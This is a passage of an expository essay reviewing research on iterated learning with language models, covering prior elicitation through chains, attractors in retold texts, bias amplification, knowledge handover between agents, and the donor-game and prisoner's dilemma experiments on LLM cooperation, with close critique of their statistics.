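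More recent models can do better if they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern models that reasoned first calculated posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), however, found that large models' stated beliefs correlated only moderately with the Bayesian answer, and that the deviations persisted even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

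Even a model that calculates posteriors correctly may not sample from them, as the theorem requires.

### Recovering GPT-4's priors

For *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, using GPT-4 at temperature 1. In one task, they asked GPT-4 to predict a man's lifespan from his current age. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the next prompt gave that age as another man's. If GPT-4 sampled from its posterior, its predictions should eventually have followed its prior over lifespans.

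The model supplied the hypotheses, and the program supplied the data. This prevents a mismatch between what a model believes and how it acts, but the method still fails if the model assumes the data arise differently from how the program generates them. The prompts also limited GPT-4's answer to a single number, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

Zhu and Griffiths chose tasks for which chains of people had already provided priors. Six concerned everyday quantities, such as the length of poems and the baking time of cakes. GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, although the full distributions sometimes differed. For example, people overestimate how long the pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4 gave more realistic answers. They estimated that the chains converged after 2 steps for lifespans but took 11 for film takings, just before those chains ended. They compared GPT-4 with people mostly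 by eye, because the human data were available only as graphs.

In the causal strength task, GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in 16 pieces of DNA exposed to a protein and in 16 not exposed to it, then estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions each affected the gene. The chains started from four combinations of strengths. They converged by the seventh step when the protein activated the gene and by the eighth when the protein suppressed it. The resulting priors looked much like people's.

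The researchers also tested whether these priors could predict new judgements by GPT-4. For activating proteins, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with the judgements, but predictions from a flat prior correlated at 0.85. For suppressing proteins, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, though the flat prior's typical error was slightly smaller. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that the chains had found GPT-4's prior.

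They then asked about events that nobody can yet check. The median predictions were 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates also depend on the program, which treated the preceding milestone, such as human-level AI, as equally likely in any year from 2024 to the predicted year.

The result for coins is the most puzzling. GPT-4 read the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and a program used that prediction to generate the next ten flips. Most chains moved towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Zhu and Griffiths considered this a match with human data, but they compared it with human chains about words. In Reali and Griffiths's coin experiment, people's predictions mostly moved back towards an even split.

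### A prior that may not exist

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation for the coins. Suppose a model doesn't sample and always predicts the proportion it has just seen. After seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 heads in 100. The program then generates ten flips with a 70% chance of heads, which may give six or eight heads, and the model repeats that new proportion.

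On average, the proportion stays the same from one step to the next, but each chain wanders. Once a chain reaches ten heads or ten tails it can never leave, so every chain eventually ends at one of the two extremes. Because the average can't change, the starting proportion determines how many chains end at each:

probability of ending with all heads = expected number of heads at the start / 10

This is drift, the same process by which a small population can lose one of two equally good traits. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. If those starts were equally common, drift would take half the chains to each extreme, which would look like a strong belief in rigged coins. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior". By the twelfth step, drift alone would have removed about 72% of the mixture of heads and tails.

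Sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't rule this out. If the model assigns 99% probability to the answer "70", it will still output "70" nearly every time.

To detect such behaviour, Cui and Yu varied the starting point, which should stop mattering if a model samples. They tested six models, all from 2024 and since replaced, at temperature 1:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
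|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, as the formula predicts | Yes |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could escape from all tails but not from all heads. This does not mean that GPT-4o has a prior that coins always land heads. The original GPT-4 was not among the six models, so its result might reflect either a real prior or drift.

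The test can rule out sampling but can't confirm it. For example, a model might have a flat prior over the coin's bias and always answer with the average of its posterior. After seven heads in ten, it would always predict 8/12, or 67%. Its chains would reach the same distribution from any start, but that distribution would be narrower than the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.22 instead of 0.29. An experimenter who mistook the answers for samples would conclude that the model expected fairly even coins, as if it had already seen 2.2 heads and 2.2 tails instead of one of each. The two Claude models may therefore expect fair coins less strongly than their chains suggest.

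Cui and Yu also repeated the lifespan task, and each model's chains ended in much the same distribution wherever they started. They took this as evidence that the models were sampling. The result does show that the models used background knowledge, since without it they would have answered with the observed age, which is the lifespan that makes that age most probable. But a model that always gave its single best estimate for a man of a given age could also produce this result. It is therefore safer to read the end of a chain as what the model tends to produce under a particular prompt than as its prior.

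### Attractors in retold texts

Perez and colleagues measured where texts ended up, which avoided assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, and ran for 50 steps under one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They used six models and ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

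The researchers scored every text on four properties. A classifier rated its toxicity from 0 to 1, and another program rated how positive it was from −1 to 1. Difficulty was roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length was the number of characters. For each model, instruction and property, they then fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

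I is the intercept of the line and s is its slope. If a second chain began where the first ended, the same line would predict its outcome, and so on. When s lies between −1 and 1, the values approach a resting point, which the researchers call an attractor:

position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity. A text that starts at −0.5 ends its first chain at 0.1, its second at 0.34 and its third at 0.44, approaching an attractor at 0.5. The attractor's strength is 0.6, because each chain covers 60% of the remaining distance. With a strength of 1, a single chain would reach the attractor from any start, and with a strength of 0, there would be no attractor.

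Strength is measured over a whole chain of 50 steps. If the pull were the same at every step, a strength of 0.6 would move a text only about 17% of the way to the attractor in ten steps. The straight line can also be misleading, because it has a single resting point. With both Llama 3 models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, and the resting point may lie between them, where few texts end.

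The line had an attractor in every case. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and in most chains it quickly fell to almost zero. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

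The result of a single step often predicted later results poorly. When models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. The donor game told its agents to modify the advice they had read, which is closer to "take inspiration" than to the other two instructions. Its newcomers may therefore have been quite free to change strategies toward the kind their model tends to produce.

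Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. This training shifted the length attractor towards shorter texts and the difficulty attractor towards harder texts, and it strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. The kind of text a chain drifts towards therefore depends partly on choices a company makes late in training.

Chains of text can also fail the theorem's requirement that every state can lead to every other. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase 450 sentences 50 times each. When the models always picked the likeliest token, most chains soon repeated one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen 2.5, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1, starting from the same sentence, settled into a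 different pair. At a temperature of 0.7, chains kept producing new sentences for longer. The researchers note that neither setting guarantees a single stationary distribution. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes related work on repeated translation and on programs that models rewrite repeatedly.

In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs used invented words to tell each other which picture they meant. The model pairs' languages were less varied than the human pairs' and more often used one word for several pictures. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of the human pairs. People's stronger preferences apparently outweighed the models', much as learners with strong biases outweighed those with weak biases in Navarro and colleagues' mixed chains.

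### Small biases and filters against them

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a chain magnifies small biases until one hypothesis takes over. Its experiments are more informative than its proof, which assumes learners who pick the most likely hypothesis and concludes that the chain settles on a peak of the prior. That conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because in the two-norm example such learners keep switching between norms forever if each sees only one gift.

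In one task, models had to work out which of five objects switched on a light, then write examples for the next call to work it out from. The researchers named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment, which was irrelevant to the puzzle but made rules in which the screen was off more likely. They tested six prompts that varied in the strength of this bias. When the examples said little about the screen, it became almost certain in five of the six chains that the screen was off. The bias grew less easily when the examples gave stronger evidence.

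In a further version of the experiment, an external program tested the proposed rule against the eight original examples at the end of each round, and the model then revised the rule. The final rules explained between 6.5 and 7.7 of the eight examples on average, depending on the model, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 without the check. The bias grew as much as before, or slightly more, because rules with the screen off fitted the original examples as well as the alternative did. Evidence from the world can therefore keep a chain accurate without removing a bias that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

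A second experiment comes closer to selection. Each chain started with 20 acronyms, of which between 2 and 10 spelled common words, and in every round the model wrote 20 more. In some chains it read its own output from the previous round. In others it read a selection from all the acronyms so far, which the researchers chose at random, from the uncommon words only or from the common ones only. The later shares of common words were as follows:

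| Common words at the start | Previous round's output | Random selection | Uncommon words only | Common words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 91% | 22% | 76% |
| 20% | 94% | 60% | 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 93% | 96% | 45% | 99% |
| 40% | 98% | 89% | 34% | 100% |
| 50% | 96% | 83% | 50% | 99% |

Random selection serves as a neutral control. The share of common words rose from every starting point even though the selection didn't favour them, which points to mutation bias. Selecting against common words countered that bias, but did little more than keep their share near its starting level. The model kept producing common words even when its examples contained none. The runs varied widely, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between random and uncommon selection is large in every row.

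### Passing on what an agent has learned

None of these chains had to preserve useful knowledge. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, a study from November 2026, measured how much knowledge a chain of agents loses when the correct answer is known. The researcher built 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that fit into a note of 300 characters. An agent plays one "life" at a time and scores from 0 to 5. Agents nearly always reached the goal with the designer's note and almost never without a note, so a low score reflects missing knowledge.

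In the basic chain, eight agents played one life each. Each agent read a 300-character note from the previous one and wrote a new note after its own life. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. All six models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra, learned less in the chain than as a single agent. For most models, eight generations learned about as much as the single agent did in four lives. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model could learn from its own history.

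Two further versions of the chain show where the loss arises. In one, each agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, agents still received a 300-character note, but its writer could first read the complete record. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest:

| What the agent knows when it plays | Average score |
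|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the complete record | 3.47 |
| The complete record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing a full record into a 300-character message lowered it by about 0.8 points. The chain lowered it by a further 1.8 points, because each writer had only the last note and its own experience to draw on. For GPT-6 Astra, too, most of the loss came from summarising summaries. For a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a single summary lowered the score about as much as repeated ones.

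GPT-6.1 Sol's scores barely changed when the researcher asked it to revise the old note, or to list what it had confirmed and what it had ruled out. Raising the note's limit to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain but a later agent can combine with its own.

These chains mostly preserved correct rules and were slow to add missing ones, rather than simply reverting to what the models already believed. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, and wrong statements stayed rare. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. The design may partly explain this, since the worlds used invented names so that nothing from training would help, which left the models with little prior knowledge to revert to. A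 norm of giving is different, because a model has been trained on a great deal of text about generosity before it sees any advice.

The loss also depended on how quickly an agent could understand a world. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds it could solve within two lives when it had its full memory, and about one point in worlds that took it five or more lives or that it never solved. Newcomers in the donor game likewise had no record of the games behind the strategies they read. A simple rule, such as giving half to everyone, could probably be passed on without one. If a rule's benefit shows only over several generations, no single player would have seen enough to explain it to the next.

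## The donor-game runs of December 2024

Researchers use the donor game to study indirect reciprocity, or helping those who have helped others. In the standard version, a donor can give up an amount c so that another player gains a larger amount b. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its resources while receiving the others' gifts. Players rarely meet the same partner again, so recipients usually can't return the favour. Giving benefits the donor only if it earns a reputation that leads later partners to give in turn.

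Vallinder and Hughes explain how this can work. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund described an image score, which rises when a player gives and falls when it refuses. If everyone gives only to players with a high enough score, a free rider saves c whenever it refuses but loses b whenever a donor knows its score. Free riding then doesn't pay if

q × b > c

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. When the benefit is twice the cost, as in the experiment, donors have to know more than half of the scores.

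Image scoring is flawed because a player who refuses to give to a free rider loses score, just like one who refuses out of greed. Players who give to everyone do as well as selective ones while there are no free riders. But if these indiscriminate givers become common enough, free riders can spread. Theorists later identified eight norms that avoid this problem, all of which let a player with a good reputation keep it after refusing someone with a bad one. To apply such a norm, a donor needs to know what the recipient did and to whom.

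### Twelve agents, twelve rounds, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes built none of these norms into their agents, because they wanted to see whether something similar would emerge. Each society had 12 agents on the same base model. Before the first game, every agent read the rules, reasoned briefly and wrote its strategy in one sentence. Under the rules, each agent's goal was to end with as many units as possible, and the best-performing half would survive and continue playing.

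Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired the agents, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other. The recipient got twice that amount. Roles alternated, so each agent was the donor in six rounds and the recipient in six.

A donor saw its own strategy, both players' resources and a short record of past gifts. If the recipient was A, the record showed what share of its resources A had given in the previous round, and to whom. If A had given to B, it also showed what B had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three steps. It didn't show A's earlier gifts. There was no record in the first round. Agents didn't know how many rounds a game had, so they couldn't plan to stop giving near the end.

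Vallinder and Hughes write that no agent met the same partner twice, which would rule out returning a favour directly. This is impossible with 12 agents and 12 rounds, because each agent has at most 11 possible partners, and only six if roles alternate strictly. They may have meant that no agent gave to the same partner twice. The discrepancy probably matters little, since donors had only the short record to base their decisions on.

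Agents who receive in the final round have an advantage. If everyone always gives half, they finish with 577 units, while those who give in that round finish with 211. Vallinder and Hughes therefore had each generation play the game twice, so that every agent received last once, and ranked the agents by their average score.

The six richest agents kept their strategies and moved on to the next generation. Six newcomers read those strategies and the final scores, and were told to modify the advice. Each run lasted ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies each on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. A run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a much cheaper and weaker model than the other two, so the results don't compare the companies' best models of the time.

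Under these rules, six agents survive however rich or poor their society is. A gift of 10 units makes the giver 10 units poorer and a rival 20 units richer, which lowers the giver's chances of survival unless later donors reward the giver. Societies don't compete with each other, so selection can favour generosity only if generous agents do better than others in their own society.

Vallinder and Hughes meant the break between generations to represent, in simplified form, users or companies replacing agents that do badly. But the new agents in a run used the same model as the ones they replaced, so a run can't show how a company's next version would behave.

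### How small differences in giving become large differences in wealth

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average number of units per agent at the end of the game. This measure is sensible because every unit given adds one unit to the society's total, but it makes differences in generosity look much larger than they are.

To see this, suppose that everyone always gives the same fraction d of their resources. Let a be what each agent about to give has, and b what each agent about to receive has. After the gifts, the recipients have b + 2da. They are the next round's donors, so the new values are:

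a' = b + 2da

b' = (1 − d)a

Starting from a = b = 10 and repeating this 12 times gives the following averages:

| Share that everyone gives | Average units after 12 rounds | Eventual growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | none |
| 20% | 37 | 12% |
| 40% | 172 | 27% |
| 50% | 394 | 37% |
| 60% | 931 | 47% |
| 70% | 2,240 | 59% |
| 80% | 5,413 | 72% |
| 90% | 12,996 | 85% |
| 100% | 30,720 | 100% |

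A society that gives 80% ends up about 146 times as rich as one that gives 20%. From 50% upwards, each additional ten percentage points of giving multiplies final wealth by about 2.4. Halving giving from 20% to 10% lowers final wealth from 37 units to 19, a difference too small to see on a plot that runs into the thousands.

Averaging over runs adds to the distortion, because the richest runs dominate the average. If three societies give 80% and two give 40%, their average wealth is about 3,300 units, and the two less generous societies account for only 2% of it. The average would be almost the same if those two gave nothing.

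### What the three models did

The average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose over the ten generations, while the averages for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o did not. The individual runs show more variation. Vallinder and Hughes plotted them on a separate scale for each model, and the formula gives the steady rate of giving that would produce the wealth at the top of each scale:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
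|---|---|---|---|
| Over ten generations | Strong growth in three runs, failure in two | Several runs rose and then crashed | Decline in all five runs |
| Top of the plot's scale | 6,000 units | 600 units | 40 units |
| Steady giving that would produce this wealth | About 81% | About 55% | About 21% |
| Change in average donation per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |

By this rough conversion, the most generous Claude society gave a share about four times as large as the most generous GPT-4o society did. That difference is large, but much smaller than the 150-fold gap between the tops of the two scales.

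Two of Claude's five runs failed, so Vallinder and Hughes overstate the result when they conclude that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities". They suspect that a society needs a minimum of generosity in its first generation to succeed. GPT-4o's results were the most consistent, although its decline was tiny in absolute terms.

Vallinder and Hughes took the changes per generation from a single run of each model, the one with the highest wealth in the tenth generation. This choice favours runs that grew, which is why Gemini's figure is positive even though its five runs together showed no upward trend. GPT-4o's donations fell even in its best run. The short version of the paper, published at the AAMAS conference in 2025, also gives these figures.

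It is also unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, but they are probably relative changes. Claude's three successful societies gave between 50% and 54% on average in the first generation. Nine increases of 4.35 percentage points would have taken them to about 90%, and to 12,000 units or more, twice the top of the scale. Nine relative increases of 4.35% would have taken them to between 73% and 79%, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 units.

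### One strategy from each end of a run

Vallinder and Hughes print a first-generation and a tenth-generation strategy for each model, taken from randomly chosen agents. Shortened, they are:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Start with 40%. Then give the average of the last three gifts on record, but at least 10% and at most 70%. | Start with 62%. Then take a weighted average of the gifts on record, mostly the recipient's own, and add 19%. Stay between 28% and 89%, and give less to anyone who gave under 24%. |
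| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Start with a moderate gift. Then adjust it to how the recipient and its partner behaved. | Start with a moderate gift. Then adjust it, mostly to the recipient's last gift, with a "dynamic forgiveness factor". |
| GPT-4o | Start with 20%. Add 10% if the recipient gave more than half and subtract 10% if it gave less, but give at least 10%. | Start with 6%. Add 7% if anyone on record gave more than half and subtract 4% if anyone gave under 25%. Stay between 6% and 42%. |

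The effect of these rules is easier to see if everyone in a society follows the same one and the additions and subtractions are percentage points. Under Claude's first rule, everyone would start by giving 40%, keep copying that, and finish with an average of 172 units. Under its tenth-generation rule, gifts would start at 62%, rise to 81% in the second round and reach the maximum of 89% in the third, and the average would be about 9,700 units. The higher opening gift explains only part of the increase. Agents following the later rule also give more than they have seen others give, so gifts grow within a game.

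GPT-4o's rules, by contrast, keep giving low. If everyone follows the first-generation rule, they open at 20%, see only gifts of less than half, drop to the minimum of 10%, and end with about 20 units. If everyone follows the tenth-generation rule, they stay at 6% and end with about 14. Under both rules, agents give more only after seeing a gift of more than half, which nobody following either rule would ever make. Another tenth-generation strategy starts at 6% and gives nothing to anyone whose record averages less than 25%, so if everyone used it, all giving would stop after the first round.

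These calculations assume one rule per society, whereas the real societies mixed a dozen. But they show how rules that all reward generosity can lead to opposite results. Agents on both models adjusted their gifts to what others had given. In these examples, the outcome depended on the opening gift and on whether an agent answered a typical gift with a larger or a smaller one.

Gemini's strategies are harder to judge because they contain no numbers. A newcomer who read "moderate" had to decide what it meant, and every agent had to decide again each time it gave. Gemini's actual generosity could therefore change without any change in its written advice.

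Strategies became longer for all three models, most of all for Claude. Vallinder and Hughes see this as a sign that some societies accumulated increasingly complex strategies. However, the prompt told newcomers to modify the strategies they read, so clauses could accumulate whether or not they increased anyone's resources. Some of Claude's clauses could never take effect as written. One raises gifts in the final 14% of rounds, though agents didn't know when the game would end. Another reverses an adjustment after round 15, but the game had only 12 rounds.

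### Punishment that hardly anyone used

In a second version of the game, a donor could also spend x units to destroy 2x units of the recipient's resources. The prompt added a warning that others might do the same to the donor. Earlier experiments with people had found that such costly punishment can support cooperation.

More Claude runs improved substantially in this version than in the original, though they still varied widely. Gemini's societies became much poorer, and the scale for its runs shrank from 600 units to 40. GPT-4o's societies became slightly richer but showed no sign of growing cooperation.

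Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, compared with 1.65% for GPT-4o agents and 0.06% for Claude agents. Gemini's losses are easy to understand, because each unit an agent spends on punishment removes three from the society. Claude's gains are harder to explain. Five runs of ten generations, with two games per generation and 72 gifts per game, make 7,200 encounters, and 0.06% of those is about four, which is too few punishments to have made whole societies richer by disciplining free riders.

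Vallinder and Hughes nevertheless write that Claude can use punishment to reach higher scores. The threat alone may have raised scores, since every agent knew that others could punish it. Or the additional wording may have led the model to write more generous strategies from the start. The five runs also varied so much that chance could explain the higher scores. A version with the warning but no actual means of punishment would help separate these explanations.

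### Larger gifts and shorter records

Vallinder and Hughes also ran versions in which recipients got 1.5 or 3 times the gift instead of twice. Claude's cooperation still increased over the generations, Gemini's still changed little and GPT-4o's still decreased. These trends can be compared across versions, but the number of units can't, because if everyone always gave everything, the average would be about 1,080 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3.

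The length of the record mattered more. When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift, cooperation grew less for Claude, and Gemini's limited growth disappeared. This seems to fit the theory that stable cooperation requires knowing whether a refusal was justified. But a longer record also contains more examples of what other agents give, and Claude's strategies often averaged over everything on record. Vallinder and Hughes consider both explanations.

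In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*), Hughes described preliminary tests that favour the simpler explanation. Claude agents seemed to punish a player who had refused to donate to a free rider as much as one who had refused out of selfishness. If that is right, Claude's societies cooperated without the kind of norm that the theory requires for stability. They may have lasted because they had few free riders, and ten generations is little time for such a society to break down.

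### Other prompts and a mixed society

Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution about several other attempts to make the models cooperate, none of them systematic. Agents cooperated when the prompt included an explicit instruction to do so. Only reminding GPT-4o agents that others would return cooperation increased their giving surprisingly little. They gave far more when they all had the same personality profile, chosen to encourage cooperation.

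None of these changes made GPT-4o's giving grow from one generation to the next, and Vallinder thought the same was true of Gemini. The level of giving was easier to change than the trend. This suggests that a high level of giving isn't enough to make it grow, although informal trials with one or two models can't establish this.

Vallinder also tried one society with all three models. The first generation had four agents of each kind, and each later group of newcomers had two of each. This society ended only slightly richer than those with GPT-4o alone, and its wealth declined a little over time. Vallinder's explanation was that the GPT-4o agents at first profited from the generosity of the others, which then adjusted their strategies. The average also moved towards the less flexible learners in Navarro and colleagues' mixed chains, but those chains had no payoffs. In the donor game, success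 may also have favoured the stingier agents.

### Percentages that don't match the experiment

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, gives a later account of the experiment. It puts cooperation at about 80% to 90% throughout in Claude's societies, at about 70% and falling for "GPT-4", and frequently below 60% for Gemini, which it ranks last.

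These percentages don't match the original results. In the first generation, the five Claude societies gave 44% to 54% on average, which corresponds to about 240 to 550 units. Steady giving of 80% to 90% would have produced 5,400 to 13,000 units from the start. The account also leaves out the two Claude runs that failed.

The figure for GPT-4o is even further off. If 70% were right, its societies would have ended with about 2,240 units, but the axis on the plot of its runs only goes up to about 40. Gemini did not come last either, since Vallinder and Hughes found that it outperformed GPT-4o. *Multi-Agent Risks* reproduces their curves of average wealth next to these percentages, and the curves are more reliable. GPT-4o's agents gave little from the first generation on, before any of them had read advice from predecessors, whereas the percentages suggest that all three models began as generous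 cooperators.

### Models that are no longer current

All three models were superseded long ago, and the results don't describe the models people use at the end of 2026. Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists 24 September 2025 as the retirement date of the second version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers can still use GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

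Running the same code on a newer model doesn't necessarily repeat the experiment, either. Vallinder and Hughes used a temperature of 0.8 so that agents with the same prompt would write different strategies. Anthropic no longer accepts a custom temperature for Claude models from version 4.7 onwards, and its latest interface has removed the setting for every model. A new Claude society would therefore differ from the old ones in both the model and how much its members' strategies vary. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again someday, which would let outsiders repeat the original Claude runs.

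## Whether the models' dispositions hold in other games and later versions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the donor game and GPT-4o last, but that was one game with one set of instructions. If the ranking reflected stable dispositions, a similar ranking should appear when the same models play other games, and perhaps when the companies' later models play them.

Most of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The same two players meet many times, so each can reciprocate directly, which was impossible or nearly impossible in the donor game.

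### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for this game. They told each model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and collected 25 strategies for each attitude. GPT-4o then turned all the strategies, including Claude's, into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds.

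The neutral strategies best show what a model writes when nobody pushes it either way. GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with one another in 99% of rounds, and Claude's earned almost the full 3 points per round. Most of both models' strategies opened by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. GPT-4o was about as cooperative as Claude in this game, even though its donor-game societies had given little from the first generation on.

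The difference between the games may explain this. Tit-for-tat is a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both models drew on game theory even when the prompt described the situation as, for example, a trade negotiation. Cooperation is also safer when the partner can return it in the next round than when a donor has to rely on strangers to return it.

Willis and colleagues then let the attitudes compete in populations of 12. In each match, a player used a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another, and players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until everyone had the same attitude. If attitudes made no difference to scores, each would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, which was 33% for aggressive players when the attitudes started out even. From that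 start, aggressive players took over in only 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, so selection worked against them.

However, new players inherited an attitude exactly and never rewrote a strategy, so the simulation has no mutation bias and no model lineage. It measures how well a model's ready-made strategies do against one another. A model could write cooperative strategies from scratch and still make inherited advice a little stingier with each revision.

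### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives the percentage of populations that ended up aggressive. The three figures in each cell are for a direct request, for a prompt that presented the game as a real-world situation, and for strategies that the model had criticised and revised. In the last column, random errors reversed 10% of moves.

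| Model | Even start | Two thirds aggressive at the start | Two thirds aggressive, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 13 / 19 | 66 / 35 / 49 | 59 / 60 / 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 14 / 16 | 36 / 41 / 50 | 41 / 61 / 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
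| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| Expected without selection | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Averaged over the prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini had the fewest aggressive endings of the four newer models in every column. It was therefore the most cooperative of the four, whereas OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, had been the least cooperative in the donor game.

The most striking figure, the 77% of Gemini 2.5 Flash populations that ended up aggressive, comes from the harshest condition, where chance would have produced 67%. With a direct request, an even start and no errors, only 2% of the same model's populations ended up aggressive. The paper's figure of 70% cooperative outcomes for GPT-5.4 Mini should also be read with care. It comes from the revised strategies with an even start and leaves out the 26% of populations that ended up neutral, although neutral players usually cooperate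 too. With a direct request, only 53% of this model's populations ended up cooperative, but fewer ended up aggressive.

Zúñiga Bolívar reports in the abstract that the outcome correlates most strongly with the provider, rather than the model generation. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion, in the discussion of related work, that the generation matters as well. That suggestion rests on a contrast between GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-4o, which did poorly in the donor game, but the two models played different games. The provider does not reliably predict the outcome either. With a direct request and an even start, the Anthropic model, the OpenAI model and one Google model all had 2% aggressive endings, while the other Google model had 14%.

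Prompt style often mattered more than the choice of model. When two thirds of the players were aggressive at the start and there were no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 12% to 59% depending on the prompt style. Averaged over prompts, the four newer models ranged only from 32% to 53% in that condition.

The two Claude versions look almost identical with a direct request and an even start, at 4% and 2%. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that Anthropic's models have kept the same disposition. But when most players start out aggressive, the figures are 36% and 12%. Part of that gap may arise because GPT-4o coded the older Claude's strategies, while each newer model coded its own.

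### Choosing every move

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models choose each move during play instead of writing a strategy beforehand. They ran seven tournaments, most of them with 24 players, in which the models faced programs such as tit-for-tat. Players with high scores multiplied from one phase to the next. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models what it was. The two models they used most cooperated at these rates:

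| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

A simple calculation shows what the incentives were. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, and let c be the chance that the match continues after each round. A player who always cooperates earns 3 / (1 − c) points on average. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + c / (1 − c) in total. Cooperation earns more if

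c > 1/2

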